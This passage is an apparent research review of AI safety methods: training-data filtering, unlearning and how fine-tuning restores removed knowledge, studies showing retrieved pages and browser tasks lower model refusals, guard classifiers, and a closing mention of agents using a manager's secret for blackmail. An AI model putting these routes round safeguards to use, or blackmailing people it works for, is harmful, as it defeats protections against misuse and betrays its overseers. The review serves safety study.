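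The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word search flags. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase of more specialised text. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to about 5%, so the classifier cleared roughly half of the documents the word search had flagged. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to make up for the documents removed.

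The standard test of this knowledge is multiple-choice and can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of unrelated subjects.

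The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, or training them further, on the papers that the filter was designed to exclude. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the model's weights. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge at all.

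Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single modern chip and costs around $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect attackers to be short of suitable text instead, since the papers and test questions used in their own work had cost another team over $200,000 to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the attacker already has the data. A filter thus makes an attacker collect and sort papers, and it probably protects best where the relevant text is scarce or hard for a novice to recognise.

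O'Brien and colleagues tried and failed to strengthen the models' ignorance with false information. They had a language model rewrite the removed papers to include falsehoods and added the results to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to overcome than a lack of knowledge. The false papers often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models guess.

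Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on habits. When other groups removed toxic and abusive text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn a precise scientific fact from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, whereas being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering would do more to stop people from getting dangerous help than to stop an AI from acting harmfully itself.

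### How much a filter removes

Anthropic's own test gave a more modest result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing alone scores 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance. The unfiltered model did not know much about these weapons, so we can learn little from the experiment about a model that does. Scores for code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

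To choose a filter, Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on artificial documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag, but running it over a whole training set would have cost too much. They used a much smaller classifier for the scan, and in one variant added Claude as a second check. Adding Claude made the filtering less effective, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages may differ too much from the artificial documents. They did not test whether fine-tuning or text in the context would bring the knowledge back.

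Filtering whole documents may be too coarse. A news story about a war can contain one paragraph on an epidemic, and a document filter has to keep or remove the whole story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead blanked out individual words and phrases. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the neighbouring subject of biology intact. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

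Rathi and Radford also tested the old objection that a model must understand a subject to decline questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The control is coarse at best, because the same models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, and a developer could not expect them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other. The model trained without medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

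Filtering appears to become more effective as models grow, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. As size increases, unfiltered models get much better at the subject that filtering removes, while filtered models improve slowly. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found it in models of up to 5 billion. Both sizes are small by the standards of current commercial models.

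Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that read protein sequences instead of sentences, which they trained without the proteins of viruses. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was noticeably worse at predicting laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viral proteins, but no worse for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and the researchers could not be confident of any loss for the other families. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Several published biology models rely on leaving out viral data as a safeguard, including Evo 2, whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms.

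Several leading developers of general-purpose models also say they remove harmful content from their training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Some of this filtering has little to do with dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Removing personal data reduces one source of privacy leaks, since a model cannot recite an address that was never in its training data, but it has no effect on the files that a user later connects.

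There is also a political objection, which is that a tool that removes one subject from a model can remove any subject. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that simple word filters can remove particular historical events, while filters built on language models can remove a viewpoint. Anyone who filters a widely shared dataset also affects models whose developers may not know about the filtering. Output filters can censor too, but users can sometimes see that a filter has blocked something, whereas a gap in the training data is harder to notice.

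### Making a finished model forget

Developers often discover a problem only after a model is finished. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced several thousand multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, and a method for making a finished model fail them. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't prove that it could help one, because a model may know the separate facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

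The method, called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), changes what happens inside the model when it reads about a hazardous subject. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks one of the earlier layers and trains the model to do two things there. On hazardous text, the activations should move towards a fixed random direction, which makes them useless to the later layers. On harmless text, they should stay as they were. In symbols, let M(t) be the activations of the model under training for a token t, and M₀(t) those of the original model. Let u be a random direction of length one, and c a number that sets how far to push. The two quantities to minimise are

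L(forget) = the average over hazardous text of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

L(retain) = the average over harmless text of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

and the training minimises L(forget) + α·L(retain), where α sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. For the harmless text Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, because text closer to the hazardous subjects tended to teach the model again what it was supposed to forget.

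The immediate results were good. Guessing would score 25% on all of these tests.

| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the missing answers from the model's internal activity, but did little better than chance. The average score for general knowledge doesn't show that the models lost introductory virology and computer security, which nurses and system administrators need, along with the advanced material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes this damage to RMU disturbing the activations indiscriminately, and proposes a version that targets only selected features.

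A more serious problem is that the knowledge often comes back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) took models that had unlearned the WMDP material by several common methods and fine-tuned them on a little general information about the same subjects from public articles. They checked that this text did not answer any of the test questions. Another language model graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. In one set of tests, the original model averaged 5.9, models unlearned by three different methods averaged between 1.0 and 1.7, and after the fine-tuning all three were back above 5. The text could not have taught them the answers, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

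Hu and colleagues traced the cause with a toy example. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred as a pair, then had it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on lists that ended at "Anthony" and never included "Mark", the model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again. If the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, it came back in every test after the longest fine-tuning. If it had occurred only once, it never came back. Unlearning of this kind makes each word less likely but leaves the association between them intact, so restoring one word restores the other. A filtered model has no such association to restore, which is probably why it resists fine-tuning for so much longer.

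RMU was somewhat harder to undo. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but could not get it to complete sentences properly, and their success depended partly on knowing which layer RMU had altered. RMU still gives weak protection compared with filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took about one thirteenth as much text as undoing the filtering of individual words.

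Researchers disagree about which texts bring the knowledge back. Hu and colleagues thought the main factor was how closely a text's subject relates to the removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that subject has a limited effect and that similar sentence structure matters more. Text used for unlearning tends to repeat the same sentence forms, and varying them made the models forget faster and relearn less. If so, some of the failures come from badly chosen training text, and developers may be able to reduce them. But a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own documents could also restore dangerous knowledge by accident, even if the documents are about something else.

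### The same models with the text in front of them

These experiments only address knowledge in the model's weights. The company assistant that summarises any page or file could run on a perfectly filtered model and still read about the missing subject on a web page.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that this defeats the purpose of unlearning whenever the aim is to stop a model from doing something. Suppose a developer removes every trace of tigers from a model, which still knows about cats, size and stripes. A user explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can now reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove stripes, and then the model could no longer deal with zebras. In symbols, if M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and x a forbidden question, there is often some prompt for which

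M′(prompt + x) ≈ M(x).

The argument applies even if unlearning works perfectly, because the user's explanation works just as well on a model whose training data never mentioned tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who unlearns a subject still has to filter the model's inputs and outputs. The paper contains no experiments. Its example also needs a user who can supply the missing idea, and a novice might not know what to explain.

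O'Brien and colleagues ran the experiment, supplying the missing idea themselves. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers. Each question had to have one correct answer that an expert would know without help, be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided, and be trivial for the same non-expert with the abstract at hand. The models took the test twice, once with only the question (closed-book) and once with the abstract as well (open-book).

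The filtered models did poorly on closed-book tests, as they should, but both they and the unfiltered models did well on open-book tests. Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt.

The test is easier than real misuse because it was designed so that anyone who could read the abstract could answer the question. A high score therefore shows that the model can find a fact in a short passage, but not that a model without a background in the subject could combine forty papers, notice that two of them contradict each other, or help somebody whose experiment has failed. Filtering might still reduce that kind of help. However, the models in this experiment were small, and O'Brien and colleagues say that they were not competitive even with others of their size. A stronger model would presumably get more out of the same passage.

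One safeguard, circuit breaking, did reduce open-book scores. It works on a similar principle to RMU. It trains small additions to several layers of the model, which leave the activations for harmless text alone and push those for hazardous text in an unrelated direction. This scrambles the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking were less likely to give the right answer even when the abstract they were given contained it. A second variant, which also disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out hidden knowledge and suppress it, had the same effect.

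Circuit breaking lets the model read a passage but prevents it from using the content, which is what a developer would want in a system with free access to the web. This differs from limiting what the model reads or checking what it writes. One drawback is that a vaccine researcher who pastes in the same abstract would presumably get the same useless answer. Circuit breaking is also fragile by itself. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made it ineffective, and none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text in the context.

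Circuit breaking may keep working if a company keeps its model's weights private, because the company can refuse to let customers fine-tune the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it cannot stop anyone from fine-tuning the model or connecting it to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the open-book result may matter less than it seems, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This is a fair answer for a chatbot that looks up a passage and repeats it, but a weaker one for an agent that reads hundreds of papers overnight and explains them at whatever level the user needs, since the user would otherwise have to do that work. Only trials with people can measure how much of the difficulty lies in finding text, in understanding it and in laboratory skill. The reply also doesn't cover any effect that searching has on the model's willingness to answer.

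### Working out what nobody supplied

A capable model might work out a filtered fact from the documents that the filter left in. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. No single document identified the city. When asked afterwards, the model could identify it as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. The model did this without writing out any reasoning or having the distances in its context, so it must have combined the facts during training. In a similar test, a model trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased.

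Treutlein and colleagues presented this as a problem for censoring dangerous knowledge, because a filter that checks each document separately would not flag any of them. This is the aggregation problem again, except that the model, not the user, combines the pieces. They also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. A working laboratory procedure does not follow from a few harmless facts in the way that a city's position follows exactly from a few distances, and parts of it may depend on experimental results that nobody could deduce.

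The protein models are a more natural example. Maiwald and colleagues found that models trained without viral proteins still predicted the effects of mutations in viruses better at the largest size than at the smallest, with about 36% of the gain seen in the unfiltered models. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, and some of their close relatives remained in this version of the training data, so the models had something to generalise from.

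Small amounts of text that a filter misses can have a similar effect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from a few French phrases quoted in its English training documents. This was one of their reasons for filtering single words.

These findings complicate the encouraging trend with size. Larger models lose more from filtering, relative to what they would otherwise have known, but they also infer more from the remaining data. The protein results fit both patterns, since the filtered models improved with size but fell further behind the unfiltered ones. For safety, a filtered model's absolute ability matters more than this gap, because a model good enough to help an attacker is dangerous even if an unfiltered one would be far better. Nobody has publicly tested a filter on a model large enough to show which effect is stronger.

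### Different knowledge for different users

O'Brien and colleagues also reply that the open-book result can be an advantage. If a filtered model can use whatever text it receives, a provider can keep hazardous material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then have the model consult the virology literature, while other users would have the same model without that access. This would answer the objection that removing knowledge from the weights also takes it from the people who need it.

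This arrangement would also move the safeguard from the model's weights to the permission to read the database. The provider would have to verify who its users are and make sure the model cannot reach the same papers another way. A general web search would defeat the arrangement for any freely available paper, and so would a user who pastes the paper into the conversation. The database protects best when its material is not public or took a lot of work to select and organise.

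*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains why developers want something like this. Unlearning treats every user the same. Refusal training responds only to context that the user has written, and anyone can claim to be a virologist. Li and colleagues had already proposed that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers, but running separate models for many groups of users soon becomes expensive.

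Roland and colleagues found a way to do this with one model. During training, their method adds a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model reads a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it, and the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and on for a hospital. In a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and a small amount of fine-tuning did not easily reverse it. For five combinations of knowledge, the method needed a fifth of the computing that separate filtered models would have taken. It also worked much better than filtering when only some of the sensitive text was labelled,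 which matters because no filter finds everything. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that are already divided into specialised parts, called experts. The developer steers hazardous knowledge into a few experts and removes them from the public version.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) rejects the shared assumption that a model should have less access to hazardous knowledge. It inserts a special marker before each hazardous sentence in the training text, so that the model learns both the content and that it is hazardous. This preserves related knowledge that a filter might damage, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so safety depends on the model refusing at the right moment.

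A removable module does not solve the open-book problem. A model with its virology module switched off should behave much like one trained on filtered data, and models trained that way answered well when given the abstract. To keep the public version from using virology knowledge, a provider therefore also has to control which pages the model can open and what users can paste in, or disrupt the model's processing of the subject, as circuit breaking does.

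## Experiments that let a model search or read pages before it answers

In the open-book tests of filtered models, a page supplied facts that the developers had left out of the training data. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, so they could not show whether reading a page also makes a model more willing to help with a harmful request. A refusal comes from the model after it has read the page, whereas a filter's verdict comes from a separate system. If reading makes refusals rarer, letting a model read anything weakens one of the safeguards on its output.

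### Refusals become rarer when models search

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first with no other context and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search tool ranked as most relevant. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often when they had the paragraphs. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very low.

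Dangerous material in Wikipedia explains little of the rise. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs included anything that two AI judges both considered unsafe. When all five paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without paragraphs to 11.4% with safe ones. In a sample of these answers, An and colleagues found that models sometimes put harmless information to bad use. One turned a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases, a model added harmful material from its own knowledge despite instructions to use only the paragraphs. The researchers suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without sources, and that answering from sources is different enough that the training doesn't carry over.

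Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave models a search tool and let them decide whether to use it. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set of harmful requests without the tool and between 85% and 89% with it. Qwen2.5-3B, Alibaba's small open model, dropped from 96% to between 55% and 82%, depending on the tool. Telling models to consider safety before searching and again before answering usually restored some of the lost refusals but rarely all. A single retrieved document caused most of the drop, and more documents or more accurate searches changed little.

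Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe. Their experiment does not fully establish this, because a search agent also has standing instructions to fetch and summarise, and they acknowledge that these may compete with the instruction to be safe. The effect appears when somebody asks for something harmful. They found no loss of safety on 250 harmless requests, so it is unlikely to matter to an employee who asks the company's summary assistant an ordinary question.

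Refusals dropped most in browser agents, which click and type on web pages. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, paired 100 harmful browser tasks with equivalent chat requests. GPT-4o attempted 12 of them in chat and 74 in the browser. OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 4 to 13, while Llama 3.1 fell from 23 to 10. Adding about 25,000 tokens of web page before the chat request did not have the same effect, so reading alone probably doesn't explain the jump. The agent also had to carry out the task step by step, and many of the steps look innocent separately.

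### One request, with and without a page

These studies changed the text, the instructions and the tools all at once. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tried to separate the effects of these changes. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, and searched the web for real pages on the same subjects. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 to 5 for relevance and, separately, for stance. A stance of 1 means the page warns or argues against the harmful act, and a 5 means it supplies what was requested. The researchers wanted one page of each stance for every request and found 1,405 of a possible 1,600. They used the pages as published, with no planted instructions, so this was not a test of prompt injection.

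Eight open models from five families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then received the requests under four conditions:

- **Request only:** the model saw no page.
- **Pasted page:** the text of the page was already in the prompt.
- **Agent:** the user gave a web address and the harmful request together, and the model fetched the page before answering.
- **Fetch first:** the model fetched the page in one turn of the conversation, and the harmful request came in the next.

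GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. The average score rose from 1.80 with only the request to 2.66 in the agent condition, and the share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. All eight models got worse. The average was 2.47 with the pasted page, so most of the increase came from having the text in the context, and fetching it added the rest.

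The increase was largest for cybercrime, at 1.5 points. A quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, which the models often supplied with or without a page. These requests raise the averages in both conditions but contribute little to the difference between them.

The kind of page made a large difference in the agent condition.

| Page | Mean harmfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
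| Irrelevant to the request | 1.72 |
| Relevant, argues or warns against the act | 2.25 |
| Relevant, partly supplies what the request asks for | 2.71 |
| Relevant, supplies what the request asks for | 2.91 |

Nawal and colleagues found that pages opposing a harmful act made the models more likely to assist with it, which they call the Safe Source Paradox. In one test, the prompt was a request for a false Wikipedia passage accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. Llama-3.1-8B refused when given only the request. When it was also given a fact-checking article rebutting the accusation, it wrote the passage and added references that do not appear in the article.

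The increase varied considerably across the eight models and was statistically reliable in five. It was largest in three Qwen models, at 0.70 to 0.97 points, while Google's Gemma did slightly better with an opposing page than with none.

When the models fetched the page before they saw the harmful request, the average was 2.44 instead of 2.66. Nawal and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has committed to it by fetching a page. The extra turn also gives the model another chance to refuse, but that can't explain the whole improvement, because adding a harmless greeting before the agent's usual prompt produced only about a third of it.

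Fetching the page first also raised accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, so it looks worthwhile whenever a system knows in advance which page it needs. An agent that has to search can't do this, because it needs the request to know what to look for. Even with the page fetched first, the average stayed well above the 1.80 for the request alone.

### Does the page supply knowledge or bring it out?

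If an opposing page contains no instructions, the harmful details must come from elsewhere. Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page often activates knowledge the model already has. They tested this on two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, using 100 requests for each. The opposing page made the answer more harmful in about a quarter of these cases, and the researchers examined where the harmful content came from.

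The pages averaged about 2 when scored as if they were answers, while the models' answers averaged more than 4. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not occur in the page. That alone proves little, because a model asked to write a letter or a program will use new wording wherever its ideas come from. The researchers also compared the answers with what the same model wrote when its refusals were disabled and it had no page to read. In most cases the answer shared more vocabulary with that text than with the page, but there were only 14 cases for one model and 11 for the other.

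In a more direct test, the researchers altered the pages and measured the probability that an answer would begin with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry". For the smaller model, the probability was 83% with no page and 18% with an opposing page. It rose back to 65% when GPT-4o replaced the words that named the harmful subject but left the warnings in place. With an unrelated page of the same length, it was 77%. The larger model showed the same pattern. The measure is crude, since the list of refusal words includes "I" and "As", but the differences are large. They are good evidence that in these two models the subject of the page causes the change, and that neither the page's length nor the act of fetching it is enough to do so.

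The low score for irrelevant pages is harder to interpret. A model told to do something harmful "based on" an article about another subject can decline because the article doesn't help. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) observed this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* when they gave models random Wikipedia articles. More of the refusals cited missing information, and fewer cited safety. An irrelevant page may therefore lower the score even if the model's safety training is no longer intact.

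Their main experiment also casts doubt on activation as a general explanation. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, giving them no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic that did not, or random documents. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 15.9% of the questions correctly without documents and 82.9% with documents that contained the answer, and Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 10.4% to 41.0%. If activation were common, documents on the same topic should have made the models more harmful even without the answer. They clearly did so only in Qwen. In Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the share of harmful answers was about the same as without documents or lower, and in Phi-4 it was slightly higher.

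Only Qwen-2.5-7B clearly showed activation in this experiment, and it is also one of the two models on which Nawal and colleagues tested their explanation. Activation looks well supported for the Qwen 2.5 family and unproven elsewhere. The tasks may account for part of the disagreement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ask for particular facts, which a small model may not know, whereas many HarmBench requests are for writing that needs little specialist knowledge.

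In both experiments, a page containing what the user wants was the most dangerous kind. Nawal and colleagues report that such a page adds 1.11 points on average and an opposing page adds 0.45, so somewhat more than half of the effect seems to depend on what the page contains.

The data filtering described in the previous section should protect against relevant pages that lack the answer, but it fails when the page contains the answer. The protection is possible because a page cannot activate knowledge that the model never acquired.

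Stored memory may affect a model much as a page does. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that save notes on how they completed earlier tasks. The notes were harmless in themselves, but an agent that retrieved them in a sensitive situation could give an unsafe response where it would otherwise have given a safe one.

### Commercial models and the decision to fetch

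Nawal and colleagues repeated the test of opposing pages on six commercial models and found much smaller effects in most of them. Excluding copyright requests, the average score rose by 0.07 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3. It rose more for two Gemini models, by 0.39 and 0.61. Most of these models refuse nearly every request shown alone, and they still refused most requests shown with an opposing page. The benefit of fetching first was less consistent. It appeared in five of the six models, but DeepSeek-V3 gave more harmful answers that way.

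These results have other limitations. All of the models are old by the standards of late 2026. An AI model scored the answers, although its scores agreed fairly well with those that people gave to 400 of the answers. Opposing and enabling pages are necessarily different, so they may also differ in length, style or authority. The user supplied the address of every page, which is realistic for an assistant that opens pasted links but less so for one that chooses its own sources.

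The researchers also checked whether models would look for pages without being given an address. They offered eleven models an optional fetching tool along with each harmful request. The smallest Qwen model used it for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. The test did not cover the models' answers, so it shows only how often a harmful request leads a model to start reading.

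A model with a fetching tool can decline to open a page, or it can open the page and then decline to help. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured these decisions separately in ten models, including newer commercial ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. They used 296 of the earlier requests, each paired with a page that supplies what the request asks for.

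With requests in English, the four commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests and about 95% of harmless requests to summarise a page, so they distinguished between the two before reading anything. After they read the page, 46.5% of their answers were harmful on average, ranging from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Overall, about 18% of the harmful requests led to a harmful answer based on the page.

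These rates are far worse than the small effects of opposing pages would suggest, which is a reason not to treat commercial models as immune. But it's unclear how much the page contributed, because this study didn't test the models without a page. The rates also include requests for copyrighted text, where an answer may count as harmful only because it copies the page.

The study mainly tested the effect of language. When requests were in one of six other languages, the ten models fetched pages for an average of 67.4% of harmful requests, up from 46.9% in English. The commercial models also gave harmful answers more often after fetching, so both chances to stop, before fetching and before answering, became less reliable. Translating only the page and keeping the request in English caused no consistent increase. This suggests that the weakness is mostly in how the models judge requests, and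 that a developer could not fix it by restricting the languages they read.

After fetching, the four smallest models gave harmful answers less often outside English, but mostly because they often failed to understand the request or produce a usable reply. Genuine refusals made up 70% of their harmless answers in English, compared with 23% to 61% in the other languages. An and colleagues had similarly found that an early Gemma model, which also refused 22% of harmless questions, looked safe with documents largely because it was bad at using them. This kind of safety will probably disappear as models improve.

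Deep-research systems, which search many times and then write a long report, may be more prone to producing harmful output. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) found that these agents produced harmful reports much more often than the same kinds of model did alone. None of the studies discussed here covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. A stronger model may refuse more reliably, but it also knows more and can do more with what it reads, so we can't tell from the older results whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

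### How well separate guards work

A separate classifier can check a page before the model reads it, check the request and the page together, or check the finished answer. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal and colleagues tried all three checks with Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

It did poorly as a page filter, flagging only 39.4% of the pages that supply what a harmful request asks for, along with 18.8% of the pages that oppose the harmful act. Better recognition of dangerous pages would help, but An and colleagues found that most unsafe answers followed safe documents, which even an accurate filter would let through.

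Shortening the pages did not solve the problem either. Summaries of 400 words reduced the average increase in six models from 0.92 points to 0.58. Excerpts chosen for their relevance to the request, a common way to save space, left an increase of 0.88. A good summary keeps the subject of the page, which seems to be enough to cause an increase in some models.

Checking the request and the page together looked much better at first. The table shows the share of cases that Llama Guard blocked when it read the request, the page or both. The harmful requests came with pages at the two extremes of stance. The neutral requests came with the same pages but asked only for a summary and the main points.

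| What the guard read | Harmful request | Neutral request, same pages | Harmless question and page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 97.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Page only | 45.6% | 45.6% | 0.4% |
| Both together | 86.1% | 35.0% | 0% |

The joint check blocked 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones, which is a good result, but the guard's detection rate was about 11 percentage points higher without the page. The additional text appears to have interfered with detection. When the request looked neutral, the joint check blocked 35.0%, fewer than the guard blocked from the page alone. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the joint check is close to a request classifier with some extra context.

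The 35.0% is not a simple failure rate, because about half of the pages oppose the harmful act and there is little reason for a guard to block a summary of a safety warning. The joint check blocked 42.2% of the enabling pages, so most of them would reach the company's summary assistant, which normally handles neutral requests for summaries. Whether a summary does harm depends on what it adds for a person who could open the same page.

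The answer filter did best. It read the harmful request and the finished answer but not the page, and the researchers counted each answer it flagged as a refusal. In this test, harmful answers fell from 46.4% to 5.1% in the agent condition and from 24.6% to 3.6% with the request only. Nawal and colleagues stress that harmful answers were still 42% more common with retrieval, but the filter cut the difference from about 22 percentage points to 1.5. This supports checking output with a program that has not read the page, even where the model's own refusals have become unreliable.

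The filter's false-positive rate was higher when the model had read a page, at 21% to 25% in the agent condition compared with 7% to 9% with the request only. All of these answers responded to harmful requests, so the figures don't measure how often the filter would block a harmless answer to an ordinary user. They suggest that page-based answers to harmful requests are harder to classify, perhaps because more of them discuss a dangerous subject without quite helping with the request.

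Results also depend on the choice of classifier. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three classifiers on the same answers. Llama Guard flagged 14% overall, Google's ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, 20%. The totals are similar, but on questions about financial crime ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% and WildGuard 23.0%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, so fraud can fall outside its categories. The researchers also looked at correct answers to harmful questions that the classifiers had not flagged, and found two common kinds. Some, mostly about historical events and nonviolent crimes, probably should have been flagged. In others, the model had hedged by calling the information purely educational.

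Llama Guard is a general-purpose classifier, and companies can build stronger ones for particular dangers, as Anthropic did with the Constitutional Classifiers described at the start. The low error rates that Anthropic published can't be compared directly with the 5.1% and the 21% to 25% above, because the tests were different. Anthropic measured how often prompts designed to get past the safeguards succeeded, and how often harmless queries in real traffic set off false alarms. Nawal and colleagues asked for harmful things plainly and measured errors only on those requests. The 5.1% is also an average over requests for everything from copyrighted text to chemical weapons, so a developer can't use it to judge whether the filter is reliable enough for the few where a single miss would be a disaster.

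## Experiments on whether what a model has read changes what it later does

Suppose the company now lets its summary assistant send messages, edit files and run programs. The assistant could then do harm nobody asked for, which a filter for harmful requests would miss.

What the agent has read could contribute to that harm in three ways. It can supply a missing fact, such as where the company's server is weak. It can provide an opportunity, such as a secret in a manager's mailbox that the agent could use for blackmail. It can also change what the agent is inclined to do once it has the means. For example, a model whose training text was full of machines that resist being switched off might be more willing to use the secret. The best way to measure any of these effects is to run the same model with and without the text, but some of the best-known experiments lack this comparison.

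### Software flaws, with and without a description

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, a short description usually goes into a public database, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that people know what to fix. Many don't install the fix right away, and in the meantime an attacker can read the same description.

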